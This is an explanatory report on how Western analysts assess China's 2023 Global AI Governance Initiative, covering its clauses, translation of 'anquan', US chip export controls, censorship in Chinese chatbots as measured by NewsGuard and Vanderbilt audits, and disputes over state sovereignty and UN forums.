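# Western Assessments of China's Global AI Governance Initiative

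## What does the Initiative say, and who has assessed it?

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short Chinese government statement on how countries should develop artificial intelligence and agree on rules for it. President Xi Jinping announced it on October 18, 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The foreign ministry published the full text two days later. Western analysts have disagreed about whether it is mainly a protest against US export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China), whether censorship and the stress on state sovereignty undercut its promises, and whether China is sincere about keeping AI safe.

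The announcement came two weeks before the UK AI Safety Summit, where governments were to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. In a column that month, *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang thought the timing helped China set the tone. The G7 countries were also about to resume their own AI talks, and in August Xi had proposed an AI study group for BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies.

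The Initiative is not binding. No other state signed it, its main part begins with "we would like to suggest the following", and it contains no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties.

### The text

*Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens with a three-paragraph preamble. It states that AI brings "huge opportunities" and "unpredictable risks", and that countries should put equal weight on development and security. Eleven suggestions follow. Critics dispute four of them: those on sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, testing and human control, and a UN institution.

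The Initiative's first suggestion is that AI development should be "people-centered". It should raise human wellbeing, protect "social security" (here meaning the safety of society, not welfare payments) and help with problems such as climate change.

The next passage, on sovereignty, is the first disputed one. It says that companies and governments supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Few governments would defend disinformation, but critics object that a country's laws may include its censorship laws. The Initiative has no clause on free expression to limit them.

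Under the heading of "AI for good", the Initiative calls on countries to respect international law and work together to keep AI away from terrorists and organized crime. It also calls on major powers to be prudent with military AI. The same clause lists "democracy" and "freedom" among humanity's common values, without defining either.

The second disputed clause concerns equal rights. Under it, every country, whatever its size, strength or "social system", should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and the technology should be available to the public on open-source terms. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Huang interpreted this as aimed at the American approach to technology competition.

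The next passage, the third in dispute, is the closest to what Western researchers call AI safety. It calls on governments to build a testing system based on levels of risk, with different rules for different tiers and categories of AI. It also calls on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Initiative says nothing more on the subject, and the ministry did not define control or name a test for it. Critics doubt that the sentence commits China to much.

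Several less contested suggestions follow:

- Countries should gradually pass laws that protect privacy and data.
- Developers should avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.
- Ethics should come first, with review procedures and clear responsibility for those who build and use AI.
- International rules should rest on wide participation and consensus, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".
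- Countries should use AI itself to guard against AI risks.

The last suggestion is to give developing countries a bigger say and more help. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but does not go as far as backing any particular body. This is the fourth disputed passage, because the choice of forum determines who has influence. Huang pointed out that developing countries carry far more weight in the UN than in the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), which looks at China's later UN diplomacy, describes the UN as a body that Beijing "increasingly believes it can control".

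The Chinese text differs from the English in a few places. The law and politics blog lcbackerblog reprinted the original with a rough translation in *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024). The Chinese version adds that AI suppliers should accept the legal jurisdiction of the country they sell to. In it, China opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate opinion abroad, which refers more clearly to the countries that lead in AI. In the Chinese clause on equal rights, China objects only to malicious obstruction and malicious disruption of supply chains, while in the English it objects to obstruction and disruption of any kind.

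### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that an official who writes about AI *anquan* may mean catastrophic accidents with very powerful systems, hackers breaking into a model, or "content security", which is control over politically sensitive material. Some analysts translate the word as "safety/security", which leaves the meaning open.

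*Anquan* occurs six times in the Chinese text of the Initiative. The official translators chose "security" or "secure" every time, so the word "safety" never appears in the English. "Security" is the obvious translation in "data security", but the aim of making AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" could have used "safe", since Chinese diplomats had written "safe, reliable, controllable" in English a year earlier. Huang noticed the change and suggested that China might be turning to more pragmatic policy concerns.

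That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but the English wording has varied since. A follow-up document in 2025 uses "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", and a 2026 speech by Xi uses both "secure and controllable" and "safe, secure and controllable". The translators' choice in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy.

Lang Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave fake news, privacy and intellectual property as examples of *anquan* problems when explaining the Initiative to Chinese readers in 2024. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, writing after the 2025 follow-up, warns Western researchers against assuming that Chinese officials mean what they do by "AI safety". Paul Triolo, one of four contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, agrees that "safety" has mostly meant public safety and social stability in China, but thinks this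 is beginning to change.

### Before and after the Initiative

Much of the Initiative had already appeared in a Chinese government paper on AI ethics. On November 16, 2022, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) to a meeting in Geneva about a treaty on conventional weapons (Xinhua, 2022). The paper calls for keeping AI "always under the control of humans" and managing risks by tier, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. It also says states should set up ethical rules "suited to their national conditions". Huang thought the Initiative went further on this last point because it made national sovereignty a principle of its own.

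China later took the part of the Initiative about developing countries to the UN. On July 1, 2024, the General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote. China had proposed the resolution and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said China proposed it because the gap in AI between rich and poor countries is widening and because China wants the UN to play a central role.

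Premier Li Qiang presented a longer follow-up, a 13-point plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. Most of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) concerns economic development, including infrastructure, data, energy, standards and public services. Point ten, on safety, is more detailed than anything in the Initiative and covers risk assessments, shared information about threats, and emergency responses. The plan omits the Initiative's sentence on human control, though it does mention "controllability". It also replaces the Initiative's attack on "unilateral coercive measures" with a milder call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Li also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

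A year later Xi came to the Shanghai conference himself, for the first time according to DW. The day before, 29 states had signed the agreement that founded WAICO. The presidents and prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke at the opening, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four points on July 17:

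1. Countries should be open, share technology and encourage open source.
2. They should take risks seriously, with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays under human control. They should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept".
3. AI should not erode the diversity of cultures and civilizations.
4. Countries should agree on a global framework, recognize the role of the UN and help the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

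Near the end, Xi added that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Initiative contains nothing as direct. But Xi's list of what China had done since proposing the Initiative covered the UN resolution, a 2024 plan for training and aid, a programme for international cooperation on using AI, and WAICO. These are mostly about spreading AI and the skills to use it, and Xi left out the 2025 Action Plan, which has a safety section. The new promises were similar: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional cooperation centers, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

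### The assessors

Most assessments that people cite in arguments about the Initiative are about one of these later documents or WAICO. Of the analysts below, only Huang wrote about the 2023 text alone. The analysts fall roughly into three camps.

Some analysts think China is acting in its own interest but that other countries can still work with it. Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, argued that the Initiative served China's wish to have access to AI and to avoid outside interference in its domestic affairs, and warned democracies not to be "naive". But Huang also found that some of its proposals resembled British, American and European ones, and recommended cooperation on specific shared dangers, as with climate change and nuclear weapons.

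Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a similar view. In 2024 Sheehan noted that the Initiative turned an earlier ministry committee's wording on human control into a principle endorsed by the top leadership, but thought it still unclear whether China's diplomacy of late 2023 reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) covers relations between the two countries, not the Initiative. Sheehan proposes that each side make its own systems safer and that the two exchange some methods for testing them. The plan does not depend on trust, because officials can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk.

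Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, writing about WAICO and the offers that Chinese contacts made around the 2026 conference, concludes that the skeptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence". By this standard, an arrangement that requires little sacrifice from Beijing may still be worth having if it improves on the current situation and gives outsiders something new to verify.

A second camp sees China's proposals as a vehicle for authoritarian norms. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), Yaqiu Wang treats the Initiative as the most notable of a series of Chinese proposals that put the state first and make no commitment to free expression or access to information. Wang expects those rights to weaken worldwide if other countries adopt the approach. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, assesses WAICO and the 2026 speech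 in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Caster calls WAICO a place to normalize "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state decides how digital technology and information are governed on its territory. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, says that Xi "said all the right words" in the speech but that China's efforts are "largely self-serving", a way to catch up on technology and export illiberal values.

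Basu also belongs in this group, and mainly assesses the Action Plan and China's work at the UN. The Carnegie Endowment published both Basu and Sheehan, who interpret China quite differently. Carnegie itself takes no institutional position on policy, including on the Initiative.

The third camp sees the Initiative as a real opportunity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, quotes it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of statements by Chinese officials and scientists. The list includes the Initiative's lines on governance technology and a UN institution but, oddly, not the one on human control. The list is useful, but MIRI collected encouraging statements and did not check them against what China has done.

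Triolo, also of the Asia Society, calls Xi's 2026 remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and points to a growing network of Chinese institutes that test AI models. Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI governance, puts more weight on Xi's promise of openness. Loke also thinks the risks Xi described overlap enough with Western worries about misuse and loss of control for Washington to coordinate with Beijing on some of them. Both are judging the 2026 speech and the conference around it. Graylin, who was in Shanghai for the conference, was less impressed after hearing from people close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information.

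Concordia AI, which studies AI safety and governance from Beijing, also comes up often in this debate. The Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes it as independent. Western analysts use it as a source on what Chinese scientists, companies and officials are doing, but it is not a Western critic itself. MIRI's list, for instance, relies on a Concordia AI publication for the views of the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng.

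## Is the clause against "ideological lines" aimed at US export controls?

The clause on equal rights to develop AI is aimed mostly at US export controls, though it does not name the United States or mention chips. Chinese diplomats had been making the same complaint in nearly the same words since November 2022, the month after Washington restricted chip sales. The clause probably also reflects a worry that rich democracies will write the rules for AI without China.

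The complaint takes up two sentences, one about holding back other countries' AI and one about disrupting the supply chain. Their key phrases fit different policies:

- **"Unilateral coercive measures"** fits the US chip controls best. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China’s Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Berlin think tank MERICS, also call the October 2022 controls "unilateral". They covered certain chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. The phrase is older than the controls, though: diplomats at the UN have long used it for sanctions in general.
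- **"Technological monopolies"** fits China's dependence on a few foreign suppliers. Nvidia dominates AI chip design, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactured Huawei's AI chips until US rules stopped it.
- **"Exclusive groups"** could mean the allied governments that later joined the chip controls, or the G7 and its talks on AI rules.
- **"Ideological lines"** matches no single policy. It fits any arrangement that sorts countries by political system, including clubs of democracies.

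### The case for chips

Huang based this reading in 2023 on two earlier Chinese statements. One was the November 2022 position paper, which complained of "malicious obstruction". According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, the US government had imposed its controls on chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips just one month earlier.

The other was a speech by China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, at the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* on July 18, 2023. China Daily quoted Zhang as saying that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small circles" and "maliciously obstructing" the technological development of others. Zhang also spoke against "decoupling". Huang took the unnamed country to be the United States and the obstruction to be its chip controls. The speech is the best evidence for that reading, because Zhang blamed one country for both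 the circles and the obstruction. The Chinese text of the Initiative, released three months later, also uses the word "malicious".

Washington tightened its export controls in October 2023, the same month China announced the Initiative, and banned sales of Nvidia's H800 chip to China. The Initiative's complaint was already eleven months old by then, so it did not originate as a reply to the new rules.

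At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Chinese contacts told Graylin that export controls and US trade blacklists still bothered them, now more than tariffs did. Their most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off those lists, except Huawei, which has accepted that it will stay blacklisted. The next most frequent was for access to TSMC's factories. This doesn't prove what the drafters had in mind in 2023, but it makes it more plausible that they meant chip controls.

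### The fear of being left out

The clause can also be read as covering who makes the rules for AI. In December 2024 Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. He also opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). His wording is close to the Initiative's "ideological lines", and he linked these barriers to rule-making as well as to access. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 speech, describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies like the Global Partnership on AI.

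The two readings are compatible, and Huang held both. Huang thought China's support for a UN institution helped it both win over developing countries and fight the chip restrictions.

The wording still fits export controls on chips better than it fits rule-making. China objects to groups that "obstruct other countries from developing AI", and G7 principles do not stop anyone from training a model. The worry about rule-making fits better with the Initiative's last suggestion, "equal rules" for all countries.

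### Self-serving, but is it wrong?

Critics have a good case that China's objection is self-interested, though it could still be right. The Strategist's 2026 commentary addresses Xi's later, similar complaint about "overstretching the national security concept", not the Initiative itself. It calls the phrase a "rather brazen" attack on US restrictions, given that Beijing itself treats trade, data, finance and rare earths as security matters. It also quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants foreign models, chips and talent because "that is what it needs at this stage".

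Loke expects China to stay interested in openness as it catches up, whereas Gao's argument implies that its interest should fade. Loke traces the policy to 2018, when the United States sanctioned the telecoms company ZTE and Xi told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". A debate followed about how much of the chip supply chain to bring home. By Loke's account, China settled on building core technology at home while keeping links with innovators abroad. Loke therefore sees Xi's 2026 speech as the result of a long evolution. In this account openness is still self-interested, since China hopes to gain money and ideas by being a reliable, affordable supplier, but that interest can last after China catches up.

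Much depends on whether openness continues to benefit China. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain why it does now. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China has only five percent of America's computing power. Releasing the weights partly makes up for this, because developers around the world improve the models for free and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them.

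The companies have less reason to be patient. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in CEIAS's collection that open weights are a coherent strategy for influence and autonomy but leave the labs unable to charge much. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has done the same with at least one of its best models.

Another defence of the complaint is that export controls make AI less safe. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that labs short of chips have less computing power left for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They said Washington would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. A shortage could plausibly reduce testing, since testing and training compete for the same chips. But the people making the argument want the chips, and Graylin found that most Chinese labs treat safety as a compliance matter. The labs might well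 use any extra computing power to train bigger models.

Graylin concludes that the export controls are "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leaders, and adapting models to them takes engineers' time. But Chinese labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

### Openness abroad, self-reliance at home

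The language of openness is in tension with what Chinese leaders say at home. In July 2025, the month of the Action Plan, Chang and colleagues reported that China was pursuing self-reliance at every level of AI, from chips to models. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi had called for an "independent and controllable" AI system, and the language about openness and global integration was more muted than before.

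China's defenders can answer that the controls caused this. Chang and colleagues partly agree, writing that earlier official documents still called for international cooperation and that the controls strengthened Beijing's belief that depending on America was dangerous. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so the controls seem to have hardened a policy that already existed.

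China's pursuit of self-reliance does not contradict the Initiative, since a country can make its own chips and still want others to sell freely. But it does suggest that China would rather have the option of foreign supply than depend on it in the long term.

### Does China meet its own standard?

If the clause is a principle and not only a protest against US restrictions, it should also apply to China's restrictions. Four cases test whether it does.

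US chip controls clearly break the clause. Washington introduced them on its own, they create a barrier in the supply chain, and Chang and colleagues describe their aim as slowing China's AI development. The United States justifies them on national security grounds, but the clause has no exception for that.

**China's rare-earth controls** also break the clause. China refines about 91% of the world's rare earths for magnets and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. It restricted exports in April 2025, which hurt Western carmakers, and expanded the restrictions in October. The newsletter Geopolitechs reported that the October rules covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese production technology. MERICS warned that the controls threatened Europe's supply of technology, including chips for AI.

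*Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the Chinese trade scholar Cui, notes that the October rules came ten days after Washington extended its blacklists to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. China suspended the rules the next month in a trade truce. Retaliation may be an understandable reason for them, but the clause has no exception for retaliation either. Geopolitechs reported that when China issued the regulations behind these controls, officials said its export controls "align with international norms" and were not meant to hinder supply chains.

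**The blocking of foreign AI sites** is a less clear case. China quickly banned the leading Western chatbots and Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models. Chang and colleagues attribute the Hugging Face ban to political sensitivity, and note that Chinese models faced no competition at home from the leading Western ones. The blocking is a barrier, but it mostly affects people in China and does little to stop other countries from developing AI. It conflicts more with the Initiative's call to share AI knowledge than with the clause against "ideological lines". The passage on sovereignty supports it, since that passage says foreign suppliers should obey local law. Despite the ban, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face in July 2026.

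**Limits on exporting China's best models** are the newest case. Reuters reported on July 7, 2026, that Beijing was considering them. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, compared the idea to a US move against foreign use of Anthropic's latest models, made a month earlier and since dropped. Two weeks after the Reuters report, the *Financial Times* reported that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). But the lab leaders Graylin met in Shanghai that month said nobody had pressed them to close their models. Graylin thought they might not have been told, officials might disagree among themselves, or the plan might be narrower than it sounded.

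On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters.

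But the July reports were about foreigners' access to Chinese models, and the draft does not restrict most of that access. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), people abroad can still use the models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The draft covers transfers of the technology itself, including installing a restricted model on overseas servers. It exempts anything already public, and companies that want to release a model openly can get an automatic licence.

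Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-linked account as saying that within a week DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Public comments closed on November 15, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December.

Under the clause, these limits are still a unilateral barrier, though a much lower one than the US chip controls. In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the limits target no particular country and that other major economies have similar rules. The spokesperson also promised WAICO members easier access to some technology, so a country's access would depend partly on membership. The ministry justifies the limits partly as a way to keep AI under human control,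 which is the Initiative's own language, even though the Initiative's clause opposes such barriers.

In July, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's forum that Xi's speech left unclear whether talk of export limits came from concern about AI systems behaving in unintended ways or from fear of losing know-how. The October draft suggests both motives, but more strongly the fear of losing know-how. It would ban exports of AI tools that write and modify malicious software, which are a real danger, but it also covers chip design and solar panel manufacturing. The spokesperson said the government would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, which makes more sense for protecting a commercial lead than for managing a danger.

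## Do censorship and state sovereignty undercut its promises?

Censorship and state sovereignty partly undercut the Initiative's promises. China's censorship of AI fits what the Initiative says about sovereignty and "social order", but conflicts with the Initiative's language on freedom, non-discrimination and shared knowledge. Sovereignty is the bigger problem because it lets each government decide what those promises mean.

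### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

China's main rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, took effect in August 2023, two months before Xi announced the Initiative. These rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes freedom and democracy. To that end, a service may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines "national unity and social stability", or spreads obscenity, ethnic hatred or false information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

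The rules on training data look milder. They require providers to use lawful sources and improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", but do not explicitly order them to delete political material. Chen (2025), a specialist in Chinese media law at Durham University, argues that in practice developers must leave such material out from the start, and that vague terms like "public order" give officials wide discretion.

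A national standard in force since November 2025 supports Chen's reading. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires developers to sample each data source and reject any with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" content, a category that includes pornography, breaches of privacy and harming the national image. They must then filter the remaining data. When they test the finished model, at least 90 percent of its sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks.

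A chatbot also cannot refuse all questions about China. It must turn down plainly extreme questions and answer the rest. The standard's suggested test includes at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, some of them on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The English translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear whether the standard's tougher parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

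The 2023 rules cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they do not require Alibaba to censor answers for a user in Uganda. But if a company trains one model for every market, any censorship built in during training will also affect users abroad.

### How much censorship do Chinese models export?

Wang relies partly on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) tested five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, on ten false claims, one of which was that Taiwan's president holds a mainland Chinese identity card. In English, the chatbots repeated the false claims 40 percent of the time, debunked them 40 percent of the time and gave no answer 20 percent of the time. NewsGuard counts non-answers as failures, so the English failure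 rate was 60 percent. In Mandarin it was 67 percent.

That audit was a poor basis for comparison, since NewsGuard gave the Western chatbots only two of the ten claims. NewsGuard ran a better audit a year later. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported a failure rate of 53 percent for seven Chinese chatbots and 24 percent for ten Western ones. Both groups faced the same claims, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). Lin and Blachez attributed the gap mainly to refusals, so the Chinese chatbots differed from the Western ones more in avoiding sensitive subjects than in spreading propaganda.

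False answers also have causes other than Chinese content rules. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in another NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, that eleven leading AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. They attribute the difference to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

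The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, assessed both laws and models in an October 2025 report (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025). It ranked five countries and the European Union by how well their laws and policies protect expression through generative AI. The United States came first with 93.8 percent and China last with 12.0 percent. India, in fifth place, scored 58.5 percent.

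Their ranking of eight models also puts the two Chinese ones at the bottom, with 31.5 percent for DeepSeek and 21.9 percent for Qwen. xAI's Grok 4 led with only 65.2 percent. But most of the score comes from a 27-item questionnaire on topics such as company policies, openness and transparency. The researchers also sent each model 64 controversial but lawful prompts, and on that part DeepSeek tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 and beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while Qwen again came last. These prompts covered subjects like reproductive rights, colonial legacies and university diversity programmes, which divide Western publics more than they concern the Chinese government. DeepSeek could therefore get this result and still heavily censor Chinese politics.

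Wang's most striking example is Sunflower, a chatbot and translation model that Uganda's government and a local nonprofit, Sunbird AI, launched in October 2025. It was built by further training Alibaba's Qwen-3. Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked it each of his questions three times in Luganda, a local language. Its answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but it described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, denied that Xi is a dictator and put a positive spin on Chinese competition with Ugandan businesses.

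Sunflower also produced an answer defending the very high pay of Ugandan members of parliament as a reflection of their hard work. Wang cites this as a case of a Chinese-based model softening criticism of a foreign government. But Colville found that answers from Alibaba's own Qwen models freely mention the public controversy over that pay. The softening must have arisen after Alibaba released the model, so Chinese censorship is a poor explanation for it. Colville worries more broadly that cheap, adaptable models give local governments more control over what people read, especially in languages that the big technology companies neglect.

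Sunflower is also an example of what the Initiative's supporters have in mind. *Sunflower* (2026) reports that the model understands most Ugandan languages better than any earlier system, and its developers released it openly. A Ugandan who had no usable chatbot before may accept one that gives evasive answers about Xi.

These tests are small, and most of them examined finished chatbots, not the weights that a foreign developer would download. Still, they all show that some of Beijing's line persists abroad, and many products could inherit it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that Qwen models were the base for 39 percent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Developers can try to train the bias out. Wang cites an earlier China Media Project study which found that some companies had tried this with DeepSeek, not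 always successfully, and that others had not tried.

### Does censorship break the Initiative's own clauses?

Chinese censorship is consistent with the initiative's passage on sovereignty. The passage calls on suppliers to obey the law of the country they sell to, and China's 2023 rules let regulators act against foreign services that don't comply. The passage also opposes interference in other countries' "social order", and protecting social stability is one of the stated purposes of Chinese censorship.

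China would also have to accept the consequences for its own companies. The Chinese text says suppliers should accept the host country's jurisdiction, which would apply to DeepSeek in Italy as well as OpenAI in China. Lin and Sadeghi mention that Italy and the Czech Republic have restricted DeepSeek over privacy and national security, and by the Initiative's standard they were entitled to do so. China also opposes using AI to spread disinformation abroad, yet Chinese chatbots produced false claims about Taiwan's elections when NewsGuard tested them. Beijing could reply that a chatbot's errors are not a deliberate campaign, and it would deny that Taiwan is a foreign country.

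Censorship clashes much more plainly with freedom. The Initiative says AI should conform to humanity's common values, including "democracy" and "freedom", and it is hard to see how a model trained to avoid criticism of the ruling party conforms to them. Article 35 of China's constitution similarly recognizes freedom of speech, but Chen writes that no Chinese court judgment has ever cited or interpreted that right, and that China signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights.

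China's written rules on non-discrimination match the Initiative and go further, requiring providers to prevent bias by age, profession and health as well as by ethnicity, belief, nationality and sex. The state's own conduct, however, conflicts with the Initiative. Wang cites a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that China is using language models in minority languages to deepen its surveillance and control of ethnic minorities. The Initiative's clause covers bias in how people apply AI, which presumably includes how the police apply it.

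China also falls short on open access because its government keeps most foreign models from the Chinese public, even though Chinese labs give away strong models of their own.

Beijing could respond to these contradictions by arguing that each country defines freedom for itself, and the Initiative's call to respect differences between countries leaves room for that argument. But if every government can define freedom as it likes, the Initiative's promise of freedom gives citizens no standard for judging their government.

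### The argument over sovereignty

This is the critics' main objection. Wang, who assesses both the Initiative and later documents, argues that such clauses normalize putting state authority ahead of international human rights standards and non-governmental scrutiny when governing cross-border digital services.

Suppose a Chinese company sells a chatbot in Germany and Belarus. Under the sovereignty principle, it should obey local law in both. German users would keep the protections of German law, but the company may have to help the Belarusian government censor its users there. A rule based on human rights would at least give Belarusian users grounds to object.

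Caster makes the same complaint about WAICO and China's recent diplomacy. Caster says that at the UN, China prefers processes that governments control to ones like the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society also take part. Basu sees the Action Plan and China's UN work as an attempt to spread domestic authoritarian norms through diplomacy and technology, and warns that a Chinese model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use the model. This warning is a prediction, though the NewsGuard audits make it believable.

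The charge that the Initiative leaves out civil society applies less to its 2023 text than to China's practice. In lcbackerblog's translation, the text welcomes "non-governmental organizations and individual citizens" and asks multiple stakeholders to participate, but gives them no vote or right to be heard. Wang quotes a China–Africa action plan for 2025–2027 in which the African side affirms the one-China principle and promises to support China's "core interests", terms that independent groups would have trouble accepting.

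Defenders of sovereignty can fairly point out that the UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states, and that many former colonies value that principle for reasons unrelated to censorship. In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande observe that many governments stressed sovereignty over AI at the UN in 2025. They interpret this as a wish to help write the rules, though they also worry about how non-democratic states might use sovereignty.

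Basu also doubts that China is winning over developing countries. They use Chinese AI selectively, and many see value in human rights safeguards. Basu thinks domestic politics explains website blocking and internet shutdowns in countries such as India and Indonesia better than Chinese influence does. In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions, but two months later 28 of China's partners founded WAICO with it. Joining an organization that offers training, however, does not mean adopting Chinese content rules.

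Democracies do not reliably protect free expression either. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, accuse China of "censorship by design" and tell democracies to judge the Action Plan by China's record at home. But they write mostly about democracies, criticizing American state laws against political deepfakes, a White House order against "woke AI", the EU's vague duties to reduce harm to society, and Brazil's temporary block on X in 2024. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) found that scores had fallen in half of the 18 countries it rates as free.

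But the differences in degree are large. Freedom House ranked China and Myanmar last, and India's score in the Vanderbilt ranking is almost five times China's. A federal judge also struck down California's deepfake law for violating the First Amendment, and if Chen is right about Article 35, nobody could win a similar case in China.

### The United States leaves the UN to China

The dispute over sovereignty has mattered more since the United States turned against UN talks on AI. In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN resolution on AI and supported China's. On September 24, 2025, at the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every country, and the United States stayed away.

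China took the opposite side. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for rules based on international consensus and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers". Caroli and Mande of CSIS consider this consistent with China's earlier positions and also self-interested, because consensus among all states would dilute American influence. They found that only the United States opposed multilateral governance. An American boycott does little to protect free expression in a forum where China is already seeking the other members' support.

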